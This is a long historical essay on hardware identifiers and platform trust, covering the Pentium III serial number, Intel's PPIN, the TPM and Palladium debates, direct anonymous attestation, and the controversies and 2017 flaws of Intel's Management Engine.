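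Gladman thought the argument over benefits and risks missed the point. He objected that Intel had made a decision that belonged to owners and had not properly consulted them. He did not oppose a serial number in principle and did not join the boycott. Intel had time to consult owners, because the number predated the Pentium III. In March the company admitted to The Register, for *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips*, that some earlier Pentium II and Celeron processors contained prototype circuitry for it, which Intel had disabled in the factory except in one batch that it missed. An unnamed Intel chip designer told the site that the circuitry was in nearly all chips of that generation, but Intel denied this.

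### China's warning

The sharpest official reaction came from China. In July 1999 The Register's *China says no to Pentium III, chip IDs and Win98* (1999) relayed a report in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that the Ministry of Information Industry had found "hidden perils" in the Pentium III and in Microsoft's Windows 98. The ministry wanted the country's PC makers to turn the serial number off. Government agencies had to turn it off on the machines they bought, and could use those machines only as standalone computers or on internal networks.

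*The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999), a translated article from the Chinese army's newspaper, described the same notice in August, with the requirement also covering banks, telecommunications and other critical sectors. Intel spokesman High told Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, Intel could still sell to the Chinese government if the number was off.

The risk of tracking cannot explain all of the restrictions. A computer with its serial number disabled had to stay off the internet, although it was no easier to track than an older one. Cao reported that the authorities forbade any government office network to connect to the internet, in an article mostly about China's dependence on foreign technology. The ministry's spokesman mentioned the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia that spring, after which thirteen domestic PC makers had agreed that Chinese products were the safest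 choice. He also said that China needed to speed up work on its own processor and operating system. The ministry had other reasons to warn about foreign technology, and the serial number gave it a concrete example.

American companies had predicted that Clipper would provoke this reaction, in which a foreign government treats a feature in an American chip as a threat to its security. Intel continued to sell in China, and its spokesmen did not mention the reaction when they told The Register why the company was dropping the serial number.

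### Why Intel dropped it

In the spring of 2000, Intel decided to leave the serial number out of its next processor, code-named Willamette and later sold as the Pentium 4. McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, quoted an anonymous Intel source who said a management committee had heard from marketing, privacy and engineering staff who all opposed including the number. The source said the security gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". Intel spokesman George Alfs confirmed the decision in Nextgov's *Intel*, adding that the Pentium III would keep its number.

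In The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN*, an Intel spokesman answered "No" when asked whether pressure from privacy campaigners had killed the number, but admitted to "an element of negativity" when questioned further. Intel's official reason was that better technologies were emerging, such as those from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the industry group that developed the TPM. An Intel insider's list of these technologies included digital certificates, smartcards and network card addresses, all of which, The Register noted, had existed before the serial number. McCullagh's source also said that Willamette would lack support for hardware digital certificates, which banks had wanted. It is therefore hard to believe that Intel was simply replacing the number with something better in the same chip.

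The Register thought that software firms' indifference had also played a part. Gelsinger had announced 30 or more commitments fifteen months earlier, but Microsoft told the site that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. Another Intel spokesman said that "the security guys" had not picked it up, although some people who managed company PCs might use it. The site itself thought that the number had never threatened privacy and that Intel had handled it extremely badly, launching it turned on by default despite vigorous lobbying inside the company.

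These explanations largely overlap. McCullagh's source weighed a small gain against a bad reputation, and the protest probably affected both. After January 1999, a bank that wanted to check the number would have had to persuade customers to find a setting, change it and restart their computers. IBM and Dell made this even harder. Few software firms would write a feature for so few users. But even if every customer had left the number on, a bank would have had little reason to rely on it, because a thief could copy it.

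Indifference alone doesn't explain why Intel removed the number. Processor makers often leave little-used functions in place, because old software may depend on them and they cost almost nothing to keep. The Register found that Intel's website had been promoting the number only ten days earlier, and inferred that the circuitry was probably already part of Willamette's design. Something made Intel abandon the feature late, and the only harm anyone at the company mentioned was to its reputation. This account relies heavily on one anonymous source, but Intel had a motive to deny that a boycott had worked, and its alternative explanation was weak.

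The protest therefore deserves most of the credit for the change of default, which took a few hours, but less for the removal of the serial number. Intel would have lost much more by dropping the number if banks and publishers had come to depend on it during those fifteen months.

### The inventory number in server chips

Intel later put a readable serial number, the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), into its server processors, including the Xeon E5 v2 family of 2013. AMD's EPYC server chips have an equivalent. The factory sets the value with fuses, as Lenovo Press' *Enabling PPIN on ThinkSystem Servers* (2024) explains.

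The main difference from the Pentium III number is who can read it. Ordinary programs could get the old number by running the CPUID instruction, but the new one is in a register that only privileged software, such as the core of the operating system, can read. Intel's processor manual describes the intended reader as a "privileged inventory initialization agent", meaning software that an administrator uses to list equipment. A program that a website sends to a browser does not have those privileges.

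According to Intel's manual, even privileged software can read the number only if one control bit enables reading and a second bit, the lock, is not set. Setting the lock prevents any further change to the controls. Firmware can therefore disable the number and lock it before the operating system loads. The open-source firmware project coreboot has code for Xeon servers that does this at the end of start-up, which closes the gap that Gladman found in the Pentium III.

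Server owners have good reason to want the number, because a data centre may hold thousands of identical processors and technicians need to know which one has developed a fault. Before Linux 5.18, according to Lenovo Press, the number appeared only in the log that a server writes after a hardware error. Administrators can now look it up at any time. Lenovo's *Intel PPIN* also describes it as mandatory for Intel On Demand, a scheme that activates extra functions in a processor after purchase. Intel therefore uses the identifier to tie its own paid features to one chip, much like the tying of software to one machine that critics objected to in 1999.

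Several differences could explain why the PPIN has caused nothing like the dispute of 1999. Its users are mostly organisations identifying their own machines, and nobody advertised it to consumers as a way for websites to recognise them. According to Lenovo's guide, the PPIN requires a Xeon or EPYC processor, which the typical home PC does not have. Intel introduced it in technical documentation, where few people outside the industry would have noticed.

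The default setting probably mattered less. On some Lenovo servers an administrator has to opt in, but on others the manufacturer hides the option and enables the number by default. Owners of those servers have less choice than a Pentium III buyer had after 25 January 1999. They are also the people most likely to read the number, and a shop or website cannot request it.

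## Trusted computing and the Trusted Platform Module, 1999 to 2015

In October 1999, nine months after the protests against the Pentium III, Intel, Microsoft, IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which later became the Trusted Computing Group (TCG). Intel cited the alliance's work when it dropped the processor serial number a few months later. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, wrote in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that the serial number had been Intel's first step towards building trusted computing functions into its processors, and that the public reaction had led the company to "seek safety in numbers", but he gave no source for this. The alliance's specification avoided two of Intel's mistakes by letting owners switch the hardware off and including a way to hide which machine was which.

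### Measuring, sealing and attesting

The alliance's main product was the specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip on the motherboard. IBM had been shipping a forerunner for over two years when *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) described it as essentially a smartcard chip fixed inside the PC. The chip generates private keys and never releases them unencrypted, so a virus might misuse a key while it controls the PC but can't steal the key.

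The TPM also records which programs the computer has started. Before each program runs, the previous program computes its hash and sends the hash to the TPM, which combines it with the value already in a register. Suppose the register starts at 0, and the TPM updates it by multiplying the old value by 10, adding the new hash and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. If the hashes of the firmware, the boot loader and the operating system are 5, 8 and 3, the register goes to 5, then 58, then 1. If a virus alters the boot loader so that its hash is 9, the register ends at 11. The real chip combines the values with a cryptographic hash function, so the virus cannot work out a later hash that would bring the register back to 1. The TPM does not stop the altered boot loader from running.

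Software can use this record to seal data, such as the key to an encrypted disk, so that the TPM releases it only while the register holds a chosen value. A key sealed at 1 stays locked when the register holds 11, or when a thief moves the disk to another machine. The TPM can also sign the register's contents for a remote party, which is called attestation. Microsoft (2003) compared attestation to the work of a notary, who confirms who signed a document without judging its quality.

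### Palladium

Microsoft wanted to build much more on this foundation through a project code-named Palladium. John Manferdelli, who ran it, said in an interview for Microsoft's press site that it had begun about four years earlier among employees who were trying to protect online films from copying and then saw wider uses for the idea (Microsoft, 2002). Palladium would add a protected area of memory that the rest of the system could not read, and secure paths from the keyboard and to the screen. A banking program running in that memory could keep its data secret even if a virus had taken over Windows. The design needed a security chip and changes to processors, chipsets and peripherals.

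Microsoft planned to ship these features switched off and let users opt in, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium* (2003). But *"Palladium" Plan for Trustworthy OS Revealed* (2002), from Directions on Microsoft, reported that even the PC's user or administrator could not modify material in the protected area without permission from whoever had secured it.

*Newsweek* revealed the project in its issue of 1 July 2002, before Microsoft was ready to answer questions. The circumstances made people suspicious. *Trusted Computing* (Hinde, 2004), a thesis on the dispute, describes a patent that Microsoft had obtained in 2001 for a "digital rights management operating system". Digital rights management (DRM) means technical limits on how people use digital content. The patent application said that a computer's legitimate user could be an adversary of the content provider. In March 2002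 Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings had introduced a bill to require copy protection in any device that could store or transmit copyrighted digital material, with up to five years in prison for selling one without it. The bill died in committee. Anderson nicknamed the TPM the "Fritz chip" after Hollings.

### Trustworthy to whom?

Anderson charged that the new machines would be more trustworthy for software vendors and media companies but less trustworthy for their owners. Copying of music and films was the obvious issue, but he thought the larger effect would be on competition. In 2003 a law firm that wanted to switch from Microsoft Office to a rival had only to install the new program, retrain its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it documents sealed to Office, it would also need a signed permission from each of them. Few firms would bother, so Microsoft could raise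 its prices. Anderson argued that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch, which gave Microsoft a strong reason to make switching expensive.

Safford, who stressed that he was not speaking for IBM, replied that Anderson and other critics had confused the TPM with Palladium and with DRM. Some of his corrections were plainly right. Anderson had written in the first version of his *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* that the chip would take charge when the PC started and check for pirated software against a list of revoked serial numbers, even if the owner had switched trusted computing off. He suggested that the American government could use the list to shut down Saddam Hussein's PCs. Safford pointed out that the TPM cannot control what a computer runs, and that no such list existed in the specification or in any product. By August 2003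 Anderson was describing the chip as a passive monitor and attributing the checks for revoked software to Microsoft's planned operating system.

Safford personally thought DRM was "stupid", but he compared blaming the TPM for it to banning encryption because terrorists might use it. The comparison works for the chip's key storage, which serves the machine's owner, but less well for attestation, which can give outsiders new power over the owner.

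He also argued that the TPM was badly suited to DRM because its makers had not designed it to resist physical attack by its owner. This is a good point about films, since one person who breaks the protection can publish a copy for everybody. It does not answer the argument about the law firm, because every customer who wanted to leave would have to break the chip in their own machines, and most would not know how. Safford did not defend Palladium, so the most worrying part of Anderson's case went largely unanswered.

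### Owner override

Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), accepted more of the design than Anderson did. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) thought that isolated memory, secure input and output, and sealed storage could all make PCs safer. He objected to attestation as the alliance had specified it. Some banks at the time accepted only Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another set it to identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would prevent this, so a bank could enforce its choice of browser. Microsoft's file servers could likewise reject connections from Samba, a free program that works with them because its developers had studied how they communicate. The owner could decline to attest, but the bank or server could then refuse her access.

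Schoen's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) proposed an "owner override", which he had first sketched on Boing Boing. In the example above, suppose an owner has installed her own boot loader and the register shows 11. Sitting at the machine and using her owner's credentials, she could tell the TPM to sign 1 instead. A virus could not do this, so the bank would still find out about changes made without her knowledge. A company that owned its employees' PCs would keep the credentials and could still enforce its rules on them.

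The override would make attestation useless to anyone who had reason to distrust the owner. Schoen accepted that attestation with an override could not stop cheating in online games or prove that a stranger's PC had done its share of a distributed calculation honestly. He thought this was acceptable because outsiders had never had such assurance. A film studio would have seen that assurance as the whole point of attestation. No technical compromise could satisfy both, since the studio wanted a truthful report even against the owner's wishes and Schoen wanted the owner to be able to prevent it.

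Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, supported an owner override in Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, as a way to remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. The companies did not adopt it. Schoen, in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, reported that those he had spoken to "have resisted" it. A legal alternative was to keep attestation accurate but forbid firms to misuse it. A 2003 post at Stanford CIS, the law school's internet centre, compared the two options and did not settle on either. It warned that such a rule would be hard to enforce because a firm could easily present an anti-competitive demand as a security measure.

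### Hiding the endorsement key

Each TPM has an endorsement key, a key pair that proves the chip is genuine. The owner cannot usefully replace it, because the manufacturer's records cover only the original. A chip that used this key directly with every website would bring back the problem of the Pentium III serial number, with an identifier that nobody could fake. EPIC's *Microsoft Palladium* made the same comparison after EPIC obtained government documents that mentioned "unique machine identifiers" in Microsoft's design.

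The alliance's first remedy was a trusted intermediary called a privacy certification authority. Before certifying a new key for a chip, the authority would check that the chip's endorsement key was on its list of genuine keys and that the chip had not made a suspicious number of requests. A user could obtain a new identity for every visit and spread these identities over several authorities so that none knew them all. Camenisch, in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, thought the worst drawback was that everyone had to trust the authority, since nobody knew who would offer such a service.

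Direct anonymous attestation, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, removed the intermediary from these transactions. An issuer, such as the TPM's manufacturer, certifies the chip once. The chip can afterwards prove that it has a certificate without showing it. Small numbers show how, if powers and products are taken modulo 77. The issuer publishes 77 and the numbers 16, 4 and 60, and keeps secret that 77 is 7 × 11. (Anyone can factor 77, but not a number hundreds of digits long.)

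1. The chip's secret is 3. It picks a random number, 2, and sends the issuer 16³ × 4², which is 9. Other pairs of numbers would also give 9, so the issuer does not learn the secret.
2. The issuer picks a prime, 7, and a random number, 4, and looks for a number whose seventh power, multiplied by 9 × 4⁴, gives 60. The answer is 67. With large numbers, only someone who knows the factors can find it.
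3. The chip adds the two random numbers to get 6. Its certificate consists of 67, 7 and 6, and it can check that 67⁷ × 16³ × 4⁶ = 60.
4. To attest, the chip disguises the certificate. It picks another random number, say 2, multiplies 67 by 4² to get 71, and changes the 6 to 6 − 7 × 2 = −8. The equation still holds, because 71⁷ × 16³ × 4⁻⁸ = 60.

The chip sends the website only 71 and proves, with a more complex version of Schnorr's challenge and reply, that it holds the three exponents that complete the equation. On the next visit it might pick 3 and send 53. The website can verify that the issuer certified the chip, but even the issuer cannot match 71 or 53 to the 67 it handed out.

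Along with the proof, the chip sends a base number raised to the power of its secret, so any website can recognise and refuse a secret that a thief has published. Anyone can check that a published secret and certificate satisfy the equation, so nobody has to approve the blacklist.

A website that keeps the same base to catch unpublished thefts also recognises its honest visitors, so Camenisch judged the new scheme less private in this respect than the old intermediary. He proposed splitting each visit into two steps. The website would first count how often the chip had visited and give it a one-time certificate, which the chip would use later in a way nobody could link to the first step. The TPM would need no changes.

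Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2007) showed in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* how corrupt administrators could violate users' privacy under the scheme. A decade later, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues reported in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that the version for TPM 2.0, the chip's next generation, had severe shortcomings and that its published security proofs were wrong.

### The European authorities

The European Union's data protection authorities met the TCG several times in 2003. In January 2004 their joint advisory group, the Article 29 Working Party, set out their conclusions in its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms*. The group noted that the industry had learned from the privacy objections to the Pentium III and that the TCG had adopted several of the authorities' suggestions in version 1.2 of the TPM specification, announced two months earlier.

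The group welcomed direct anonymous attestation as an improvement but observed that it was optional, with applications rather than users choosing between it and the intermediary. The group asked the TCG to make random identifiers the first choice and to limit the use of names to short periods. It also rejected some TCG companies' claim that individuals were free to accept or refuse the system. At work, the employer counts as the TPM's owner and decides for the staff. People could still choose at home, but the group wondered how long this would last, because strong industry backing was likely to make the TPM "a necessary feature to participate in the information society".

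Cryptography that protects privacy cannot remove that pressure. A website that accepts anonymous attestations does not learn whose computer it is, but it can still turn away anyone whose browser it does not approve. Bechtold (2004), in *Article 29 Working Party Report*, quoted the Working Party's warning as evidence against the "opt-in myth" of trusted computing.

### Why the chip outlived Palladium

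Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003. In May 2004 the American trade press reported that Microsoft had shelved the project. Microsoft denied this, but said it was revising the design because customers and software companies wanted the protection without having to rewrite their programs. Only a small part of the project reached buyers, mainly BitLocker, a disk encryption feature that can seal its key in a TPM. It was included in the business and top-end editions of Windows Vista.

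Palladium probably suffered from the bad publicity, but it also had a practical weakness that would have hurt it anyway. Chip makers had to change their processors and software firms had to write protected versions of their programs, and neither gained much until the other had acted. The TPM didn't need this coordination. It was cheap, worked with existing versions of Windows and Linux, and was useful to a company that wanted to protect its own keys. According to the Trusted Computing Group (2004), by early 2004 three firms were making the chips and IBM and HP were selling business PCs with them.

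Most owners did not use their TPMs. Many PCs arrived with the TPM switched off, and hardly any of the infrastructure needed for attestation to strangers existed. Safford wrote in 2002 that IBM had never recorded the endorsement keys of its chips, because no customer had asked. Without them, no authority could confirm that an IBM chip was genuine. A home user in 2008 could leave the TPM off and lose little except a convenient way to encrypt the disk, although Anderson had predicted that by then the cost of turning trusted computing off might be "simply intolerable".

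Privacy engineering explains only a small part of why the TPM survived. PC makers were selling chips without direct anonymous attestation while the protests were at their height, and few owners ever used a website that requested attestation. Direct anonymous attestation probably mattered more to regulators, who asked for better guidance and did not oppose the chip.

The opt-in default mattered, but it had not kept the Pentium III serial number in use, which Intel also switched off by default and software firms also ignored. Unlike the serial number, the TPM was useful to its owner even if no outsider ever contacted it. It also had many makers, so protesters could not boycott a single company as they had boycotted Intel.

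Trusted computing drew public attention before it became obscure. In 2002 it was the subject of a *Newsweek* cover article, and opponents had a website calling for letters to the alliance's members. Most of the anger was about Palladium, and when that faded, the remaining chip seldom did anything the critics had warned about. In Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012), the writer Cory Doctorow, an early opponent, spoke warmly of TPMs, provided that owners chose which keys the chip trusted. He blamed TPMs and similar technology for locked-down phones and consoles, where the manufacturer made that choice.

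The best explanation for the TPM's survival is that outsiders did not use it, so its survival is poor evidence that people had accepted attestation. Objections returned when the chip became harder to avoid, first in 2013, when German officials worried about TPM 2.0, and later when Microsoft required it for Windows 11.

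## Intel's Management Engine and AMD's security processor, 2006 to 2026

Owners could leave the TPM unused because it does nothing until software on the main processor sends it a command, but on all but the oldest PCs with Intel's Management Engine, the main processor cannot start without the engine. Intel first sold business PCs with the engine in 2006, and from 2008 it put the engine into almost all its chipsets, the chips that connect a processor to the rest of the computer. Few people outside the industry knew about it for most of the next decade.

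### A second computer in the chipset

Intel's Management Engine is a management processor with its own operating system. It sits in the chip that carries data between the main processor and devices such as the disk, keyboard and network card. Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, by Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, notes that this position gives the engine access to almost all the data on the computer. Version 11, introduced in 2015, has a core based on the 486, a PC processor from 1989, and runs MINIX, an operating system written for teaching. The engine keeps running while the PC is switched off, as long as it has mains power or a charged battery.

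The engine runs only firmware that Intel has signed. Intel also compressed the code with unpublished tables, so people who copied version 11 out of a PC could not read it until the Positive Technologies team reconstructed the tables.

On some business machines the engine also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), Intel's software for remote administration. According to Purism, a maker of Linux laptops and one of Intel's harshest critics, AMT needs a processor from Intel's vPro business line, an Intel network card and the corporate version of the engine's firmware. A support department can use it to repair a PC whose operating system no longer starts:

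1. The technician's computer connects over the network to a port that AMT reserves on the broken PC.
2. The network card passes the message to the engine without involving the operating system.
3. The engine checks the technician's password.
4. The technician switches the PC on, watches its screen from a distance, starts it from a repair image and reinstalls Windows.

Without AMT, a company with offices in several cities would have to send someone to service a computer in person. Purism accepted that Intel had built the feature because businesses asked for it, and "not as some conspiracy of remote access to all hardware", but still thought it was a backdoor in practice.

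Home PCs without AMT still had the engine because Intel also used it for other tasks. It starts the main processor, manages power, and on many PCs runs the TPM as firmware in place of a separate chip. The EFF reported that its modules included code for tracking and wiping stolen laptops, and reportedly code for DRM.

### How the suspicion grew

Processors rank software by privilege in numbered rings, with the core of the operating system in ring 0. In 2006 Joanna Rutkowska, a Polish security researcher, demonstrated Blue Pill, a program that installed itself beneath a running copy of Windows and controlled it from there. Researchers gave hidden layers below the operating system negative numbers. In 2009 colleagues at her company, Invisible Things Lab, gained access to the Management Engine, which they called ring −3.

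The engine used 16 megabytes of the PC's main memory, and the chipset was supposed to keep the main processor out of it. The researchers remapped the protected memory to addresses that the main processor could write to, and put their own code there for the engine to run. The attack worked whether or not AMT was on. It did not work on the next chipset, where Intel had added protections. Another researcher, Patrick Stewin, used the older chipset's engine to record keystrokes.

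Vassilios Ververis found a different weakness by studying how companies set up AMT. He bought a certificate from the web company GoDaddy for about 60 euros, and the engine accepted it as authority to configure a PC remotely. On the chipset he tested, remote configuration remained possible even when the BIOS showed AMT as off, so an owner who had never used AMT had no reason to look for the weakness.

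Rutkowska returned to the subject in 2015 with *x86 harmful*, which went through the parts of a laptop that its user has to trust, from the USB ports to the graphics chip. She worried that Intel could move more and more sensitive functions into the engine, out of the operating system that users can inspect and choose, and that the engine was an ideal hiding place for malicious code. Neither worry required Intel to have bad intentions. She proposed a laptop without permanent storage of its own, whose firmware and files the user would carry on a separate stick, so that a compromised engine would have nowhere to keep stolen keys.

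The argument reached a wider public in June 2016, when Boing Boing published *Intel x86s hide another CPU that can take over your machine* (2016) by Damien Zammit, an open firmware developer. He warned that the engine was a control mechanism that "no one is allowed to audit or examine", and that whoever broke into it could infect PCs almost undetectably. Intel called its critics misinformed and denied putting backdoors in its products. That November, Hackaday's *Neutralizing Intel's Management Engine* (2016) described the engine as "the single most dangerous piece of computer hardware ever created", although nobody had yet publicly broken into its current versions.

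The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for software that users can study and change, cared less about the risk of a break-in. Its *Intel ME and why we should get rid of ME* objected that Intel was in effect letting third parties decide how people could use files on their own machines. It considered free replacement firmware "basically impossible" because the engine would accept only Intel's firmware. Better security could not answer this objection, since Intel, not the owner, would still control the engine.

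In January 2018, two serious processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, were in the news. Morgenstein (2018), in *Intel Management Engine*, urged Free Software Foundation supporters to hand out a printed report on the engine at events about the flaws. The foundation's president, Richard Stallman, wrote the report's foreword, which other sites reposted, including Imixs in *The Attack on Our Freedom as Computer Users* (2018). He called Meltdown and Spectre mistakes, but the engine "an intentional back door".

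### The flaws of 2017

By then critics had more concrete evidence. On 1 May 2017 Intel (2017) disclosed a critical flaw in AMT, affecting firmware versions 6 to 11.6, that let an attacker without a password take control of the management functions. The security firm Embedi, which had reported the flaw, explained that when someone logs in to AMT, their computer sends a code calculated from the password, and the firmware compares it with the correct code. But the firmware compared only as many characters as it received, so an attacker could log in by sending an empty code. Techdirt's *Recent Intel Chipsets Have A Built-In Hidden Computer* noted that the bug had gone unnoticed for seven years.

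The flaw was severe, but a remote attacker could use it only on PCs where someone had both enabled AMT and provisioned it, meaning set it up with a password. The EFF observed that PCs commonly arrived with AMT enabled but not provisioned, although on some Windows PCs an ordinary user could complete the setup. Intel said consumer PCs were not affected, according to CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service*. An intruder could control the screen and keyboard or start another operating system, as a technician could, but could not read memory directly.

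Attackers eventually exploited the flaw, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited flaws with a deadline of 28 July 2022 for fixing it, according to stack.watch's *Intel Active Management Technology (AMT), Small Business Technology (SBT), and Standard Manageabilit*.

The EFF responded within days. Customers could turn off AMT but not the engine itself, and the EFF called leaving them exposed without an opt-out "an act of extreme irresponsibility". It wanted Intel to document the modules, let customers audit the code, and provide a supported way to disable the engine. Where the engine was indispensable, it wanted owners to be able to install a minimal version that outsiders had checked. Until then, the EFF doubted that Intel processors were suitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure. Intel sent the EFF two corrections, about where the engine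 is located and whether two attacks came from one bug, but neither addressed the demands.

On 20 November Intel (2017) announced more flaws, this time in the engine itself and its equivalents for servers and small devices. It had reviewed the firmware after outside researchers reported problems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Intel security update* listed eight vulnerability numbers. The first announcement included Intel's sixth-, seventh- and eighth-generation Core processors, the standard choice in PCs since 2015, and several lines of Xeon server chips. Intel later extended the notice to engine versions as old as 6.

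These flaws affected many home computers because they did not depend on AMT. Positive Technologies' attack required local access to the machine, but Purism's *Measuring the Intel ME to create a more secure computer* predicted that a remote version was only a matter of time on PCs with AMT turned on.

Intel wrote the fixes, but owners had to wait for their computer's maker to adapt and release them. SecurityWeek named Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, HPE, Lenovo and Panasonic among the companies preparing updates. Even on an updated PC, an attacker who could write to the chip that stores the firmware could restore an older, vulnerable version, which still carried a genuine Intel signature.

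### Why owners could not simply delete the firmware

Enthusiasts could remove the engine's firmware completely from the GM45 chipset of 2008, according to Hackaday. Intel then gave the engine work that the PC could not do without. The Positive Technologies researchers reconstructed how version 11 starts:

1. Permanent code in the chip checks Intel's signature on the header of the firmware's main section and loads a small module called RBE.
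2. RBE verifies the checksums of three more modules: the kernel, a system library and BUP, short for "bring-up".
3. BUP sets up the clocks and power supply and waits for the main processor to start.
4. BUP starts the other modules named in a signed list, which provide everything from the network connection to media protection.

An owner who deletes too much of the firmware can make the PC unusable. If the firmware is missing or its early modules are damaged, the PC does not start. With other damage, it may start and then shut down after about 30 minutes.

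Nicola Corna's free program me_cleaner erases modules that the engine doesn't need to complete its first three steps. The signature stops anyone from altering a module without Intel's key, but the engine can still get through those steps after modules belonging to the fourth have been deleted. The program leaves RBE, the kernel, the library and BUP. On Purism's laptops with version 11, it shrank the code from 2.5 megabytes to 360 kilobytes, about 14 per cent of the original. Purism had removed 90 to 92 per cent on the previous generation, but that figure overstates the reduction because it excludes code in permanent memory, which nobody could erase and which the older engines had more of.

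The Positive Technologies team found a second method in August 2017. Intel gives motherboard makers a program for configuring the engine, and copies circulate online. In its files the researchers noticed a setting called "reserve_hap", with a comment that spelled out High Assurance Platform, an NSA-linked programme for secure government computers. When they switched the setting on, the engine stopped responding to the operating system.

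Ermolov and Goryachy worked out why by reading the code. With the setting on, BUP finishes preparing the hardware but never starts the remaining modules, and waits in a loop until the PC restarts or shuts down. They found no code that would let the engine leave this state and were fairly sure that there was none. The setting also changed something in Boot Guard, Intel's check on a PC's start-up software, but they could not find out what.

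Intel confirmed the connection and said it had made the changes at the request of equipment manufacturers, whose customers were evaluating the US government's programme. It said the changes had undergone only limited testing and were "not an officially supported configuration". The government's suppliers had thus obtained a rough version of the switch that the EFF had publicly requested three months earlier.

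But neither method stopped the attack that the same researchers presented that December, because it used a flaw in BUP, which has to run for the PC to start. They had warned in August that the setting did not protect against errors in the earliest stages of startup.

### Disabled, reduced and removed

Sellers and campaigners used "disabled" for several different conditions, and buyers who took the word literally could overestimate what they were getting.

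| Condition | What someone has done | What still runs or remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Turned on the High Assurance Platform setting | The start-up modules run each time; the rest of the firmware stays in storage |
| Reduced, or "neutralized" | Erased most of the firmware with me_cleaner | The four start-up modules and the code in permanent memory |
| Removed | Run the PC with no engine firmware at all | Nothing, but this works only on the oldest chipsets |

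Purism combined the first two. It explained that if the setting failed, the engine still could not load the erased modules. When Purism first ran me_cleaner on its newer laptops, the Wi-Fi card worked only some of the time. Its developer traced the fault to the card's clock signal, which the engine controls, and found that one section of configuration data had to stay. Keeping that section then prevented the machine from switching off properly. The High Assurance Platform setting did not exist in the firmware version Purism had shipped, and turning it on made the power light blink until he took out the battery. Using a newer version from Intel, with settings copied from the old one, he finally got the engine disabled and the Wi-Fi working.

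As a manufacturer, Purism received processors with their configuration fuses still unset, whereas most buyers get a machine on which someone else has already set them. Some of these fuses, once burned, require the engine's firmware to stay complete. In October 2017 the company announced that its laptops would ship with the engine off. Its founder, Todd Weaver, said that disabling it had been "long believed to be impossible".

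Timothy Pearson, an engineer at Raptor Engineering, wrote in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* (2017), a message to coreboot's mailing list, that the engine was "limited but NOT disabled" and that attackers could still break into the remaining code. He had an interest in saying so, since Raptor was bringing out workstations with IBM processors and open firmware. But the December attack showed that he was right about that code. Another message on the list, in *Hardware vendors offering systems with Intel ME disabled*, said that Intel sold nobody hardware without the engine, and that the setting was the closest it had come to doing so.

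System76, an American seller of Linux computers, announced in November 2017 that a firmware update would disable the Management Engine on its laptops with sixth- to eighth-generation Intel processors. The company left the engine running on its desktops. According to Neowin's *Linux hardware vendor outlines Intel Management Engine firmware plan*, System76 promised that laptop owners would lose no functions. The company knew that the update relied on a setting Intel did not support, and *System76 to disable Intel Management Engine on its notebooks* (Nistor, 2017) reported that it urged Intel to keep the option to disable the engine in future chips.

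In December shoppers noticed that Dell, the first large manufacturer on the list, offered some laptops on its website with the option "ME Inoperable" for $17 to $30, depending on the model, according to HEXUS's *Dell now offers PCs Intel Management Engine disabled*. Dell told PC Perspective (2017) that the public offer was a mistake. It said it had provided the option for years to selected commercial customers who asked, but had kept it private because it could also disable other functions. Dell directed interested buyers to a sales representative.

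Dell's explanation is plausible, given the trouble Purism had with Wi-Fi. It also means that customers with enough purchasing power could already get the engine turned off while Intel offered nothing to the general public. Even large companies could not always remove it, though. Techdirt reported that Google wanted the engine out of all its servers, but modern machines might not boot without it. Hackaday's *Factory Laptop With IME Disabled* (2020) still treated a laptop with the engine turned off at the factory as news, and noted that the engine was still inside.

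### A backdoor or bugs?

The dispute was partly about what "backdoor" means. If the word covers any access reserved for one party, Stallman could make his case from public facts, because only Intel can sign code for the Management Engine, a processor with access to nearly everything on the PC. When Intel denied building backdoors, it was answering a narrower charge, that it had hidden an entrance for itself or for an intelligence agency.

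There is suspicion but no proof of the narrower charge. Critics pointed to the High Assurance Platform setting, asking why a programme linked to the NSA would need protection from the engine if the engine was safe. Ermolov and Goryachy thought the setting probably existed because government agencies want to close off every route by which data might leak. An agency that knew of a way in would want the same protection for its own machines, so the setting is consistent with either explanation. It is good evidence that some government customers regarded the engine as a risk.

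The login bug would have been a poor universal backdoor, since it could not be used remotely on most home PCs, and comparing too few characters is a common programming error. Still, it looks like something a spy would want, and a skilled saboteur would disguise a backdoor as a mistake. The Positive Technologies researchers, who had unpacked version 11 and had a strong professional incentive to announce a backdoor, reported bugs and a hidden off switch instead. Their work cannot rule out a backdoor, because they could not read the permanent code directly and had to infer it from a copy in pre-release firmware. A Chinese industry association called the engine a backdoor in 2024, but that did not settle the matter either.

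In June 2017 Microsoft described the best-documented misuse of that year. A group of hackers it called PLATINUM had sent stolen documents out of computers through an AMT function meant for technicians. The function was off by default, so the group first needed administrator rights on the network. It did not need a bug or a backdoor, because the function worked as Intel had designed it. The traffic passed through the engine and so bypassed the Windows firewall, which bore out Rutkowska's worry about a hiding place.

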